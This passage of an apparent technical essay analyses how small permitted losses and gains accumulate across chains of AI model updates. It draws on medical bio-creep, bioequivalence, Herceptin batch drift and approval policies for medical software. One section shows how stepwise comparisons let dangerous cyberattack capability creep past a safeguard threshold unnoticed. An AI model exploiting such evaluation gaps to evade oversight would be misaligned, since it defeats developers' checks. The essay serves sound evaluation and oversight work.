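Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses a similar schedule and concludes that it rules out bio-creep "in the family-wise sense". This is true only of decline caused by false certificates, because ten correct certificates, each with a 2-point margin, still allow a loss of almost 20 points. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, point out that tolerances accumulate even when the developer controls the errors.

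The developer can learn much more by adding up the measured differences than by adding up the verdicts. Suppose each of the five 1-point losses is measured on a fresh sample of 6,000 items, and the measured losses happen to equal the true ones. Their sum has a standard error of √5 × 0.37, or 0.82 points, so the 90% interval for the total loss runs from 3.7 to 6.3 points. The whole interval is above a 2-point margin, even though every update passed.

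### A measured chain of four updates

Usama and Qadir applied four updates in sequence to each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The updates covered medical questions, legal questions, a new rule for filing news articles, and altered facts. For each update, they declared in advance which questions it should affect. They then counted how often the final model chose a different answer from the original model on questions outside all four declared areas.

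| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed after four ordinary updates | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Answers changed after four anchored updates | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Upper limit for the anchored chain, from adding the four steps | 12.0% | 17.6% |
| Upper limit for the anchored chain, from comparing first and last | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Anchored updates also train the new model to reproduce the existing model's choices on a set of unlabelled questions. This greatly reduced the drift, but the model also learned fewer of the altered facts in the last update.

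Adding the upper limits for each step gave a total more than twice as high as the limit from the direct comparison. A developer who would tolerate changes to 10% of answers would reject both anchored chains based on the summed limits but accept both based on the direct comparison. Each step's limit includes its own allowance for sampling error, and the sum also assumes that every update changes different answers and that none change back. In the same study, updates trained separately from the same model changed many of the same answers, mostly ones the original model had been unsure about.

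The order of the updates also affected drift. When Qwen received the news and facts updates first, the ordinary chain's drift peaked at 56.3%, while the anchored chain's never exceeded 4.1%. These figures count every changed answer, including improvements, so they do not measure lost accuracy. They also come from multiple-choice questions, where changes are easier to count than in conversation.

### Steady drift, random drift and selection

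How fast drift grows depends on whether the changes tend in one direction. If every update lowers capability by δ, k updates lower it by kδ. If the changes are independent and average zero, gains and losses partly cancel. Their variances add, so if each change has a standard deviation of σ, the total change has a variance of kσ² and a standard deviation of σ√k.

However, developers usually choose among candidate updates, often for speed or cost, and this can turn random changes in accuracy into a steady decline. Suppose a developer makes ten candidates for each update, and their effects on accuracy average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Suppose also that faster candidates tend to be slightly less accurate (a correlation of −0.3). The fastest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations faster than the mean, so choosing it lowers accuracy by an average of 0.3 × 1.54 × 0.5,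 or 0.23 points.

| Updates | Steady loss of 0.5 points each | Typical drift from random changes of 0.5 points | Average loss when choosing the fastest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 23.1 |

The selected changes look milder than the random ones at first, but after 25 updates they have done more than twice as much damage. Even with random changes, about one chain in five would be more than 2 points worse than its reference after 25 updates.

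Changes made to save money vary in how much they affect accuracy. Balachandran tested several on small classifiers. Storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits left the median accuracy almost unchanged, but replacing them with an approximation of half the rank lowered it by 14 points. A test would easily catch a loss that large, but a consistent loss of a fifth of a point is harder to catch because it is much smaller than most margins.

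A developer who tests many candidate updates can also end up choosing one that passed by chance. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer testing 100 candidates, each with a true loss of 2.05 points, slightly above the 2 points allowed. When the developer tested each one at the 5% level, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The excess loss in this simulation is tiny, but a developer who keeps making candidates until one passes has the same problem with any test that is sometimes wrong.

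The problem gets worse if the developer reuses the same test items for later updates, because earlier results then influence which models it builds and tests next. Usama and Qadir show that the error budget must cover every path the developer might have taken. With four candidates at each of five steps, the fifth step's share of the budget must be divided by 4⁵, or 1,024. Testing each update on new items avoids this extra division.

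Applying such a correction to a test for harm has the opposite effect, because requiring stronger evidence of harm makes harmful updates easier to release. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a developer tested a candidate on one or more types of task and released it unless it showed a significant loss on at least one type. One type had a true loss of 2.2 points against a tolerance of 2. The developer released the candidate in 92.7% of trials when this was the only type, and in 99.7% when there were 32 types and a correction for the number of tests. Using a non-inferiority test, the developer released the 32-type candidate in 2.6% of trials. In the chain of five updates above, dividing the 5% level by five would raise the cut-off for z from 1.645 to 2.33, so each loss would be even more likely to go undetected.

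### Small steps towards a dangerous capability

Gains also add up. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) considers agents that improve the software around a model, and proves that if every adopted update brings a guaranteed minimum gain, the total gain is at least the sum of those minimums. The paper is about wanted improvements, but gains in dangerous capabilities add up in the same way.

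Suppose a reference model completes 20 of 200 cyberattack tasks (10%), and the developer has promised stricter safeguards if the rate reaches 20%. After each update, the model completes eight tasks that the previous version failed and fails five that it completed. The net gain is 1.5 points, with z = 0.8, so no comparison between consecutive versions finds a significant change. The seventh update brings the total to 41 tasks, or 20.5%, which is over the threshold. A comparison with the reference model would have shown a significant gain by the fourth update at the latest, when the success rate was 16%.

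Certificates for each step also have limited value here. If each one guarantees that an update gains less than 2 points, five updates could still close almost all of the 10-point gap between the reference model and the threshold, and a sixth certified update could cross it.

Since the threshold is an absolute level, the developer can test each version against it without comparing versions. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the relevant kind, the developer could require the upper end of the 90% interval to stay below 20%. The fourth update would fail, because it completes 32 tasks (16%) and its interval extends to 20.3%. However, the developer has to repeat the dangerous-capability evaluation after every update.

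Changes are also unlikely to cancel out when developers select updates for a related skill. If candidates that are better at ordinary programming also tend to be better at finding software vulnerabilities, choosing the candidate that programs best each time steadily improves both skills. The risk may also grow faster than the score. If an attack has ten independent stages that must all succeed, raising the success rate at each stage from 80% to 90%, perhaps over several small updates, raises the success rate of the whole attack from 11% to 35%.

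### Why cryptographers can chain indistinguishability

Cryptographers regularly use the *hybrid argument* to prove that an encrypted message looks like random noise. They construct a series of intermediate objects, called hybrids, between the two and show that no efficient algorithm can tell any hybrid from the next. From this they conclude that none can tell the first from the last, an inference that fails for model updates.

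An algorithm's *advantage* on a pair of objects is the difference between its probabilities of answering "yes" when given one and when given the other. Advantages add up as margins do, so if the advantage on each neighbouring pair is at most ε, the advantage on the first and last of k steps is at most kε. This is safe in cryptography because ε must be *negligible*, which means that as the key length n grows, ε eventually falls below one divided by any fixed power of n. The number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, so kε is also negligible. If each step gives an advantage of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, a million steps give at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁸, though with about 2¹²⁸ steps the argument would guarantee nothing.

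A 2-point margin is much larger than the margins used in cryptography, since 50 steps of that size add up to 100 points. A developer could use much smaller margins, but would have to establish them by sampling, whereas cryptographers derive their bounds from assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. Keeping the total below 2 points over 20 updates would require a margin of 0.1 points for each. At a 12% flip rate, 80% power would then take about a million items per update, compared with 2,570 for a single 2-point comparison. An equivalence test also covers only the benchmark the developer chose, while a cryptographic proof covers every efficient algorithm for detecting a difference.

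### Testing neighbours, or testing every pair

Some monitoring proposals compare each version with the one before it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for systems based on language models, measures the share of requests for which consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering or refusing. If 1% of outcomes change at each of 20 updates, the last version could differ from the first on up to 20% of requests. It is impossible to tell from the 20 figures alone whether the changes accumulated or cancelled out.

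The alternative is to compare every pair. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) does this for eight AI systems, mostly from different developers. It uses "drift" to mean distance from an expert's answer, not change between versions. The 47 participants rated each system's answers to 62 questions against reference answers, and the systems' average deviations ranged from 77.6% to 80.5%.

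Eight systems make 28 pairs, and all 28 passed an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. With a 3-point margin, 24 passed. Aledhari and colleagues attribute the four failures to the most extreme systems, although they name only three pairs: Llama against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. When the systems are ranked by deviation, neighbours are at most 0.8 points apart, so testing only neighbours with a 3-point margin would probably have produced seven passes. Even if all seven were correct, they would guarantee only that the first and last systems were less than 21 points apart. By contrast, if all 28 passes at 5 points are correct, no two systems differ by as much as 5 points.

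The study's verdicts are doubtful. It reports using an unpaired test, but its published confidence intervals imply an uncertainty of at least ±3.2 points for any pair of systems, so even two systems with identical scores would fail at 3 points. A paired test could plausibly have produced the reported results, because the systems' scores were strongly correlated across questions (0.90 on average).

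If the developer keeps each version's answers to the same items, testing every pair takes little more work than testing neighbours, because each further comparison is only a calculation. However, most of the pairs add little. Of the 28 pairs among eight versions, seven compare a version with the reference model and measure the drift, and seven compare neighbours and help to find the update that caused it. One pair belongs to both groups, so 15 pairs remain. These matter mainly to customers who skip versions, since someone moving from version 2 straight to version 5 will notice the combined effect of three updates.

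## What happened in medicine when each treatment was compared with the last

Once doctors have a treatment that works, it is often unethical to give trial patients a placebo instead. Researchers therefore compare a new treatment with the current one, often in a non-inferiority trial. Doctors may accept a slightly less effective drug if it is cheaper, safer or easier to take. If that drug becomes the standard, the next drug may be compared with it and be slightly worse again. The gradual decline that can result is called *bio-creep*.

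Suppose a migraine drug prevents two more migraine days a month than a placebo does, and each new drug must be less than one day worse than the last. The second new drug could be barely better than the placebo, even if both trials reached correct conclusions. Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) argue in *A victim of its own progress* that this is a real risk for drugs that target CGRP, a molecule involved in migraine, because doctors already have several such drugs of similar effectiveness, but they present no measurements showing a decline.

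### Are new treatments worse on average?

Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, checked whether the new treatments in non-inferiority trials tended to be less effective than the standard ones, as they would be if bio-creep were widespread. They used a public register, which also lists trials that never reached a journal. They found 113 non-inferiority trials from 2000 to 2007, of which 83 met their criteria, and obtained final results for 63 of the 74 that had finished. On average the new treatments did slightly better, so Beryl and Vach concluded that bio-creep was "not imminent, at least on average". Their conference abstract doesn't give the size of the effect.

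Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, later described their group's estimate from registered trials as close to zero. They cite a similar average from 170 published trials. These averages are evidence against a general decline, but there could still be a decline in a particular field. The averages also pool separate trials and do not follow any chain of treatments from start to finish.

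Gladstone and Vach studied how well the margins in 174 trials would keep inferior treatments from passing. For trials with a yes-or-no outcome, the median margin was 10 percentage points, five times the margin Singh used for compressed language models. They simulated each trial 10,000 times, varying the new treatment's true effect, and counted how many of the treatments that passed were truly worse than the standard. They repeated this under three assumptions about the treatments entering trials.

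| Treatments truly worse before testing | Average share truly worse among those that passed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

Gladstone and Vach focused on the middle row, where the median trial's figure was 56%, and concluded that most margins gave too little protection. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that 69% of new treatments are worse. They acknowledge that the observed averages fit the first row better, but warn that some fields may be less fortunate. The calculation also counts even a small loss as a failure. It shows that the usual margins let through many slightly inferior treatments, but not that medical care has got worse.

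### Simulated chains of ten trials

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated chains of trials. Each chain began with a trial of a drug against a placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs. Patients taking the placebo suffered the outcome, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients taking the first drug, a *hazard ratio* of 1.5. The researchers called a drug ineffective if its hazard ratio against placebo was 1.1 or less.

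They ran 1,000 chains for each of nine assumptions about how good the new drugs were. The table gives the worst result under each set of conditions.

| Conditions | Chains that approved an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 6.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies randomly | 13.3% |
| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% |
| The same fall, with uncertainty about the standard drug ignored | 48% |

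Under the first condition, about 1% of chains or fewer led to the approval of an ineffective drug, for most assumptions about the new drugs. The other conditions break the *constancy assumption*, that a drug works as well in a later trial as in an earlier one. A drug's effectiveness could fall steadily if patients who had found an effective drug stopped volunteering for trials. Larger trials helped only partly. Even when each trial continued until 500 patients had suffered the outcome, up to 10.2% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug.

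The strict test in these simulations helps to explain the low rates. A new drug had to retain at least half of the standard drug's effect, after allowing for uncertainty in both the old and new trials. By the researchers' formula, even in the largest trials, a drug in the second trial of a chain typically had to do about as well as the standard in the observed data. An approved drug also became the new standard only if its estimated effect was higher than the current standard's. In one chain the researchers describe in detail, the median standard drug was as effective after the last trial as at the start.

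Their definition of bio-creep was also narrow. On the logarithmic scale they used, a drug counted as ineffective only if it had less than a quarter of the first drug's effect, so a chain that lost half the effect would not count as bio-creep.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson's main simulations drew every new drug from the same population, however good the current standard was. In a variation, they made new drugs slightly weaker on average than the current standard. This is especially relevant to AI models, because developers usually build a new version from the last one. In one setting, the change raised the share of chains that approved an ineffective drug from zero to 23%. Ignoring the uncertainty about the standard raised it to 44%.

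A first trial that overestimated its drug's effect by chance also made all the later drugs look better against placebo than they were. In another setting, the first drug's average estimated effect corresponded to a hazard ratio of 1.93 in the chains where an ineffective drug was eventually approved, compared with 1.74 in the others. The true hazard ratio was no more than 1.5.

### How a trial can hide a loss

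Patients do not always take the treatment they are assigned. If 10% of each group switches to the other group's treatment for reasons unrelated to their health, a 10-point loss looks like an 8-point loss. The same would happen to a 10-point loss between two AI models if a scorer marked 10% of answers wrongly.

Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020) report in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* that if 10% of patients switch treatments, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. They also modelled four trials in a row, in which each new treatment was another 10% less effective than the original standard. When everyone took the assigned treatment, the first inferior treatment had a 2% chance of being accepted. When 30% of patients in each group switched, the fourth treatment had a 7% chance of becoming the standard, despite being 40% less effective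 than the original. If all four trials were equally likely to pass, that 7% implies each had about a 50% chance of passing.

Excluding the patients who switched can introduce a different error. Mo and colleagues describe a trial that compared reduced and continuous doses of arthritis drugs. 37% of patients in the reduced-dose group went back to continuous treatment because their disease was poorly controlled. Those who stayed on the reduced dose probably had milder disease, so an analysis limited to them could make that dose look better than it was. The investigators concluded that the reduced dose was non-inferior within a margin of 20 points.

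A margin can also turn out looser than its designers intended. Leening and Mahmoud (2021), in *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, reviewed 59 heart trials. In one, the designers expected 30.8% of patients with a standard heart valve to have complications and allowed the new valve up to 8.5 percentage points more, a relative increase of 28%. Only 9.6% of patients with the standard valve had complications, so the same margin allowed a relative increase of 89%.

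Leening and Mahmoud worry about bio-creep in stents (tubes that hold arteries open) and heart valves, because researchers may test each generation only against earlier ones. They also describe a stent-like scaffold that dissolves in the body. Its designers expected it to cause fewer late blood clots than ordinary stents and to require a shorter course of anti-clotting drugs. Several trials found it non-inferior for early clots, but longer follow-up found more late ones, and the manufacturer stopped selling it. This isn't evidence of bio-creep, because the failure happened at a single step, where researchers measured too little for too short a time.

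### Generic drugs

Regulators usually compare each generic drug with the original product. The two are *bioequivalent* if a study shows that the body absorbs, on average, between 80% and 125% as much of the drug from the generic as from the original. The limits are reciprocals, since 1/0.8 is 1.25.

Because every generic is compared with the original drug, approving more of them doesn't move the later ones further from the original. Two generics can still differ from each other by more than either differs from the original. In principle, one could deliver close to 80% as much of the drug as the original and another close to 125%, in which case the second would deliver about 1.56 times as much as the first.

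Friesen and Walker used simulated studies of 24 patients to examine this problem for warfarin, a blood thinner. Suppose that in such studies one generic delivers 92% as much drug as the original and another delivers 108%. If each patient's absorption varies by about 20% between occasions, the 90% confidence intervals are roughly 83% to 102% and 98% to 119%, so both generics pass. But the first generic delivers only 85% as much as the second, with an interval of 77% to 94%, so the pair fails when compared directly.

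*Dissolution Studies of Generic Medications* presents laboratory evidence that equivalence between medicines sold in Argentina isn't always transitive. The experiments measured how the medicines dissolved in test vessels, so they don't show whether switching between them affected patients.

Chains can also form before a generic appears, because the original manufacturer keeps refining its formulation. Anderson and Hauck studied such chains in *The transitivity of bioequivalence testing* (1996). They found that when successive formulations differed little or not at all, one could be fairly confident that the second and third reformulations were equivalent to the first formulation, but not that the sixth was. For example, if each reformulation reduced absorption by 5%, absorption would be 86% of the original after three reformulations and 74% after six.

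They also found that transitivity became less reliable as the individual studies became more powerful. This is probably because a small study has a wide confidence interval, so a formulation usually passes only if it is very close to its predecessor. In a large study, formulations with real differences well inside the limits can also pass, and those differences add up.

### When the reference product changes

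A fixed reference works only if it stays the same. Trastuzumab, sold as Herceptin, is an antibody used against breast cancer. Living cells produce it, so batches vary. Other companies make close copies called *biosimilars*. While developing one for Samsung Bioepis, Kim, Song and colleagues documented changes in Herceptin itself that affected its ability to direct immune cells to kill tumour cells, known as ADCC (*Drifts in ADCC-related quality attributes of Herceptin®*, 2017).

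Lee and colleagues at the same company analysed up to 154 batches of Herceptin. The product changed twice in both Europe and the United States, then returned to its earlier profile. The researchers excluded the altered batches when setting the range that the biosimilar had to match. Including them would have widened that range.

The changes also complicated trials in patients. According to *Influence of pneumatic transportation on the stability of monoclonal antibodies*, two biosimilars exceeded their equivalence margins because they might have been better than Herceptin, and further analysis attributed this result to changes in Herceptin. A biosimilar could therefore fail an equivalence test because the reference drug had got worse.

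The Center for Biosimilars' *In Extension Study, Patients Exposed to ADCC-Shifted Lots of Reference Trastuzumab* reports that patients who received the altered batches had lower event-free survival, a measure of how many patients avoid events such as the cancer returning. The researchers said their study lacked the statistical power to test whether the drug's immune activity affected survival, so it remains uncertain whether the altered batches harmed patients.

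According to *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology*, developers of two biosimilars used laboratory comparisons to find the altered batches, which routine monitoring after approval had missed. *Monoclonal antibody biosimilars for cancer treatment* calls such drifts rare and counts only two reports for cancer antibodies. But the small number of reports is weak evidence that drifts are rare if routine monitoring can miss them. *Drifts in N-Linked Glycosylation Result in ADCC Potency Variation of Perjeta®* documents changes in another breast cancer antibody, sold in China, between August 2020 and October 2021.

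The Herceptin case is good evidence that a product can change while keeping the same name, but it is not an example of steady bio-creep, because the product recovered.

### How medicine limits bio-creep

Regulators use the original product as the reference for generics, and they also try to base margins on an effect that earlier trials measured against placebo. Gladstone and Vach explain that US and European guidance sets two limits. One aims to preserve part of the standard drug's advantage over placebo, typically at least half, and the other is the largest loss doctors would consider acceptable. The trial should use the smaller of the two.

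Preserving half of the effect does not prevent bio-creep if each new drug becomes the basis for the next calculation. Three steps that each preserve exactly half would leave an eighth of the original effect. Lev and colleagues recommend basing the margin at least partly on the comparison drug's own placebo-controlled trials. They also suggest three-arm trials that include the new drug, an established one and a placebo for a limited time. With a placebo group, researchers can check the trial's assay sensitivity (its ability to distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one) and measure the remaining benefit directly. But Schumi and Wittes note that using a placebo may be unethical when an existing drug is known to save lives.

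Gladstone and Vach propose a third limit, chosen so that fewer than half of the treatments that pass are truly worse, even if 69% of those tested are worse. For a standard treatment that works 80% of the time, the margin would be 7 percentage points, and a trial would need about 700 patients for 80% power, slightly more than the median of 635 in the trials they examined.

Researchers can also avoid a chain by testing several variants together. Quartagno, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *The DURATIONS randomised trial design*, apply this idea to finding the shortest effective course of a drug such as an antibiotic. A series of ordinary trials might compare 20 days with 17, then 17 with 14, and so on, allowing another loss each time. The DURATIONS design instead works as follows:

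1. Assign about 500 patients at random to several durations, such as 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 days.
2. Fit one curve showing how the cure rate depends on duration.
3. Find the shortest duration whose cure rate is within the margin, such as 10 points, of the rate at 20 days.
4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the patients to estimate the uncertainty, and choose a duration long enough to allow for it.

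The design compares every duration with the same reference, so the allowed loss does not build up. The curve also uses data from all 500 patients, although each group has only about 70. In one simulated case, the design recommended a shorter course that was still long enough in 98.2% of runs and one that was too short in 1.8%. It found the shortest adequate course in whole days in only 9.8% of runs, and usually recommended a longer course than necessary. In some other cases, the risk of recommending too short a course exceeded the 2.5% target.

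An AI developer could test a model in the same way at several levels of compression or with several limits on its reasoning. The method works best when the variants have a natural order and performance changes smoothly between them. It can't include updates the developer hasn't made yet.

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

For both drugs and models, small permitted losses add up when each new one is compared only with the last. The incentives are also similar. A cheaper model, like a more convenient drug, may be worth a small loss, and developers may not notice how many such losses they have already accepted.

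But AI developers have a large practical advantage. Drug researchers can seldom repeat an earlier trial under the same conditions, so they often have to assume that the old drug still works as well as it did. An AI developer can run the reference model and the latest version on the same questions, without denying anyone treatment. It can also use thousands of questions, which allows much narrower margins than a trial with a few hundred patients.

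This advantage depends on preserving the reference model's weights, instructions, tools and serving software. Otherwise the reference may change as Herceptin did, and an update could pass because both versions have got worse. Live tests on users also lose some of the advantage. If faulty routing sends some requests to the wrong version, the two versions will look more alike, as two drugs do when patients switch treatments.

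Medicine also has a partial parallel to checking that an AI update is not more dangerous. Six of the trials that Leening and Mahmoud reviewed compared drugs for other conditions with placebo, because regulators wanted evidence that the drugs did not raise the risk of heart problems by more than a set amount. Earlier drug approvals could not shift the placebo reference. Comparing each AI update with the original reference model can keep the reference fixed in the same way.

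AI's greatest disadvantage compared with medicine is that models change much faster than treatments. Ten successive drug trials could take decades. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, and at that rate a developer would make ten in about two years. Smaller changes to prompts and software could add many more steps. The averages from medicine are fairly reassuring, but they come from a much slower process in which new drugs are often separate inventions. This makes them weak evidence that a long series of updates to one model would be safe.

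## Rules for approving a series of updates

A developer who plans many updates has to decide which earlier versions each new one must match, how large a loss to accept, and how often the tests may be wrong. Every rule should use a non-inferiority test for wanted capabilities. Zhang and colleagues calculated the chance of approving an update that loses 20 points when the tolerance is 5 and the standard error is 10. The chance is about 56% under a rule that rejects updates only for statistically significant harm, and less than 0.1% under a non-inferiority test.

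### Comparing every version with the reference model

The most direct remedy is to test each new version against the reference model, as regulators test generic drugs against the original product. A correct pass then means that the total loss since the full evaluation is smaller than the margin, however many updates came before. The test can still be wrong up to 5% of the time, but a false pass doesn't weaken later tests, because the next version is compared with the same reference.

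Later versions tend to disagree with the reference on more items, so testing them requires a larger test set. If the flip rate rises from 12% to 25%, a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin and 80% power needs about 3,860 items instead of 1,855.

The developer can skip marking items on which the two versions give identical answers, because those answers are either both right or both wrong. Balachandran tested this method on 715 pairs of classifiers and on fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The language models disagreed with their predecessors on up to 31% of items, so the developer would have skipped more than two thirds of the marking.

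This remedy works only while the developer can still run the reference model unchanged and grade its answers the same way. Reusing saved answers takes less compute, but there are none for new test items. Rerunning the reference model also checks the test itself, because if its score has moved by more than chance would explain, something in the setup has changed.

The test items also need to be kept out of the training data, or a later version can score well on them after losing the underlying skill. Changing the items or the marking rules makes new scores incomparable with old ones. If items leak, a developer who can still run the reference version can replace them and run both versions on the new set.

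### Dividing a total margin among the updates

Sometimes a direct comparison is impossible, for instance because a supplier has withdrawn the reference model. The developer can then choose a total acceptable loss and divide it among the updates, since the losses at each step add up to the drift.

When a developer divides a fixed margin equally among updates, the number of test items needed for each update grows with the square of the number of updates. If the margin is 2 points and there are five updates, each equivalence test needs 25 times as many items as one direct comparison with a 2-point margin, or about 64,000 items at a 12% flip rate.

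The developer must also know the number of updates in advance or use shrinking margins. Margins of 1 point, half a point, a quarter of a point and so on never add up to more than 2 points, but the tenth margin is only 0.002 points, so in practice the series would have to stop well before the tenth update.

A developer can use less of the budget on some updates by recording how much loss each test leaves possible. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, recommend reporting the smallest margin that the data support instead of a pass or fail result at a fixed margin. If the data rule out a loss of more than 1.1 points, the update uses only 1.1 points of the budget, even if the rules allowed 2. The error probabilities still add up across updates.

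Critics have objected that a margin chosen after seeing the data cannot support a formal test. A 2003 objection was that an identical second experiment would pass at the reported margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning answer that decision makers need a reliable limit on the loss, which the reported margin provides 95% of the time. Their answer seems right for reporting, but a developer deciding whether to release an update still needs a limit chosen beforehand.

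### Acceptable updates as arrows between models

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) study how a regulator could let medical software change without reviewing each update separately. They represent which updates are acceptable as a directed graph, where an arrow from one model to another means the second may replace the first.

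The main example is software that detects a disease. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients it identifies, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. There is an arrow only if neither measure falls by more than the margin and at least one rises.

These arrows do not chain. Suppose the margin is 5 points and three versions have these scores:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
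|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% |

Version 1 is an acceptable replacement for version 0, and version 2 for version 1, because each step improves one measure and lowers the other by only 2.5 points. But version 2 is not an acceptable replacement for version 0, because it is worse on both measures. With a margin of zero, acceptability would be transitive, but the developer could never accept a small loss on one measure in exchange for a gain on the other.

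Feng and colleagues compared four policies for testing proposed updates:

- *Reset* compares each proposal with the latest approved version, at the 5% level.
- *Baseline* compares each proposal with the first version, also at the 5% level.
- *BAC*, named after the "bad approval count" it controls, compares each proposal with every approved version.
- *BABR*, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", works like BAC but tolerates more errors if the software keeps improving.

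BAC tests a proposal against the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure, a procedure called *gate-keeping*. The proposal must pass every test, as it must when several capabilities are tested separately, so BAC can use the same error level for each comparison no matter how many versions it has approved.

A proposal that fails can be tested again as new patient data arrive, up to a maximum waiting time, and BAC divides the error level among these tests. If another proposal is approved in the meantime, the waiting proposal must match that version as well.

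### An error budget over a window

BAC also limits errors over many proposals. It counts an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any version approved earlier. In the simulations, it kept the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time points to at most 0.2. It does this by giving each proposal an error level and requiring the levels of the tests that end within the window to add up to at most 0.2. With one proposal at each time point, the levels average at most about 1.3%.

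When a test drops out of the window, its share of the budget becomes available again. Otherwise, an unlimited series of proposals would exhaust the budget, and eventually even excellent updates would have almost no chance of approval. However, the guarantee covers only one window at a time, so a limit of 0.2 per window allows about 2.7 bad approvals over 200 time points.

BABR replenishes its budget faster when a version proves better than the last *benchmark*, an approved version that had proved better than the benchmark before it. BABR limits the ratio of the expected number of bad approvals to one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. If it counted approvals instead of new benchmarks, a developer could gain extra budget by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable replacements for the other.

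### What happened in the simulations

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 0.05. In the first, a developer made proposals at 200 time points. Each proposal lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other, and the developer alternated which measure lost. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 time points and then switched between worsening and improving every ten time points, for 100 time points in all.

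For comparison, the table includes the two extreme policies of never updating and approving every update. In the second simulation, specificity and sensitivity differed by at most 0.001, so the table lists only specificity.

| Policy | Gradual decline: final specificity | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: final specificity | Rise and fall: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
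| Never update | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.697 |
| Reset | 0.719 | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.790 |
| Baseline | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.765 |
| BAC | 0.781 | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.786 |
| BABR | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.786 |
| Approve everything | not reported | not reported | 0.712 | 0.762 |

In the first simulation, Reset approved about nine updates per run, and both measures fell by about 0.07, more than the margin allowed for a single update. BAC approved about one update per run. Baseline did almost as well as BAC, which supports using a fixed reference to counter gradual decline.

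Baseline did badly in the second simulation because the first version was weak. Once the software had reached about 0.80, a proposal that scored 0.75 was still about 0.05 better than the original, so Baseline approved it. It approved about 42 updates per run, compared with two for BAC, and repeatedly lost earlier improvements.

Reset did slightly better than BAC here, partly because its error level was less strict. It also benefited from the requirement that at least one measure improve. Sensitivity and specificity seem to have risen and fallen together, so a proposed update that made the model worse would have failed that requirement. A plain non-inferiority rule would have given Reset less protection. The requirement would not help much with a language model tested on 20 skills, because almost any update improves at least one of them.

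BAC is conservative, so it can delay good updates. In another simulation, the developer retrained a model on a growing dataset over 40 time points. The model's final specificity was between 0.954 and 0.958 under every policy that allowed updates. But its average specificity over the period was 0.858 under BAC, 0.879 under Reset, and 0.928 when the regulator approved everything.

These results suggest that, for wanted capabilities, a developer should compare each update with the reference model and with the later versions that improved on it. Comparing only with the highest-scoring version is risky because its score may be partly due to luck. Comparing with every approved version avoids having to choose among them, and takes little extra computation if the developer has kept those versions' answers.

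Baseline's weakness is harmless for dangerous capabilities. If one update makes a model worse at cyberattacks and a later one restores the original level, the model is no more capable of them than the one the developer fully tested. Comparing the updated model with the original is enough, provided the original evaluation is still a sound basis for judging the risk.

### Repeating the full evaluation

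Feng and colleagues acknowledge that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without rejecting many good updates. They suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. Language models change so quickly that their developers would probably need to schedule reviews by the number of updates as well as by date.

A full evaluation can find changes that the routine comparisons do not measure, such as a new skill or a new way around the safeguards. Repeating it limits how long such a change can go unnoticed, but gives no protection between evaluations.

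The review also gives the developer an up-to-date reference. Repeated replacements can form another chain, so the developer should still compare each new reference with the original or set a limit on the total loss from all replacements.

### When conditions change

BAC's guarantee assumes that the patients and the data stay much the same. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption with proposals that were worse than the current version on average. When conditions affected all versions equally, BAC approved 0.02 updates per run. When the versions' accuracy rose and fell at different times, some bad proposals looked better for a while, and BAC approved 0.82 updates per run. The average specificity was 0.687, compared with 0.711 when no updates were made.

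A fixed benchmark avoids this problem because the old and new versions answer the same questions. But the questions may stop representing what people use the model for. If customers move from short programs to large software projects, an update could score as well as the old version on the benchmark and still do worse at their current work. The developer then needs new questions drawn from current use, and has to run the reference version on them too.

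In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) replaces the assumption of constant conditions with a limit on how much they can change between periods. The method runs several approval strategies in parallel, from rejecting everything to approving everything, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. The software can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty, and leave the case to a doctor, for example.

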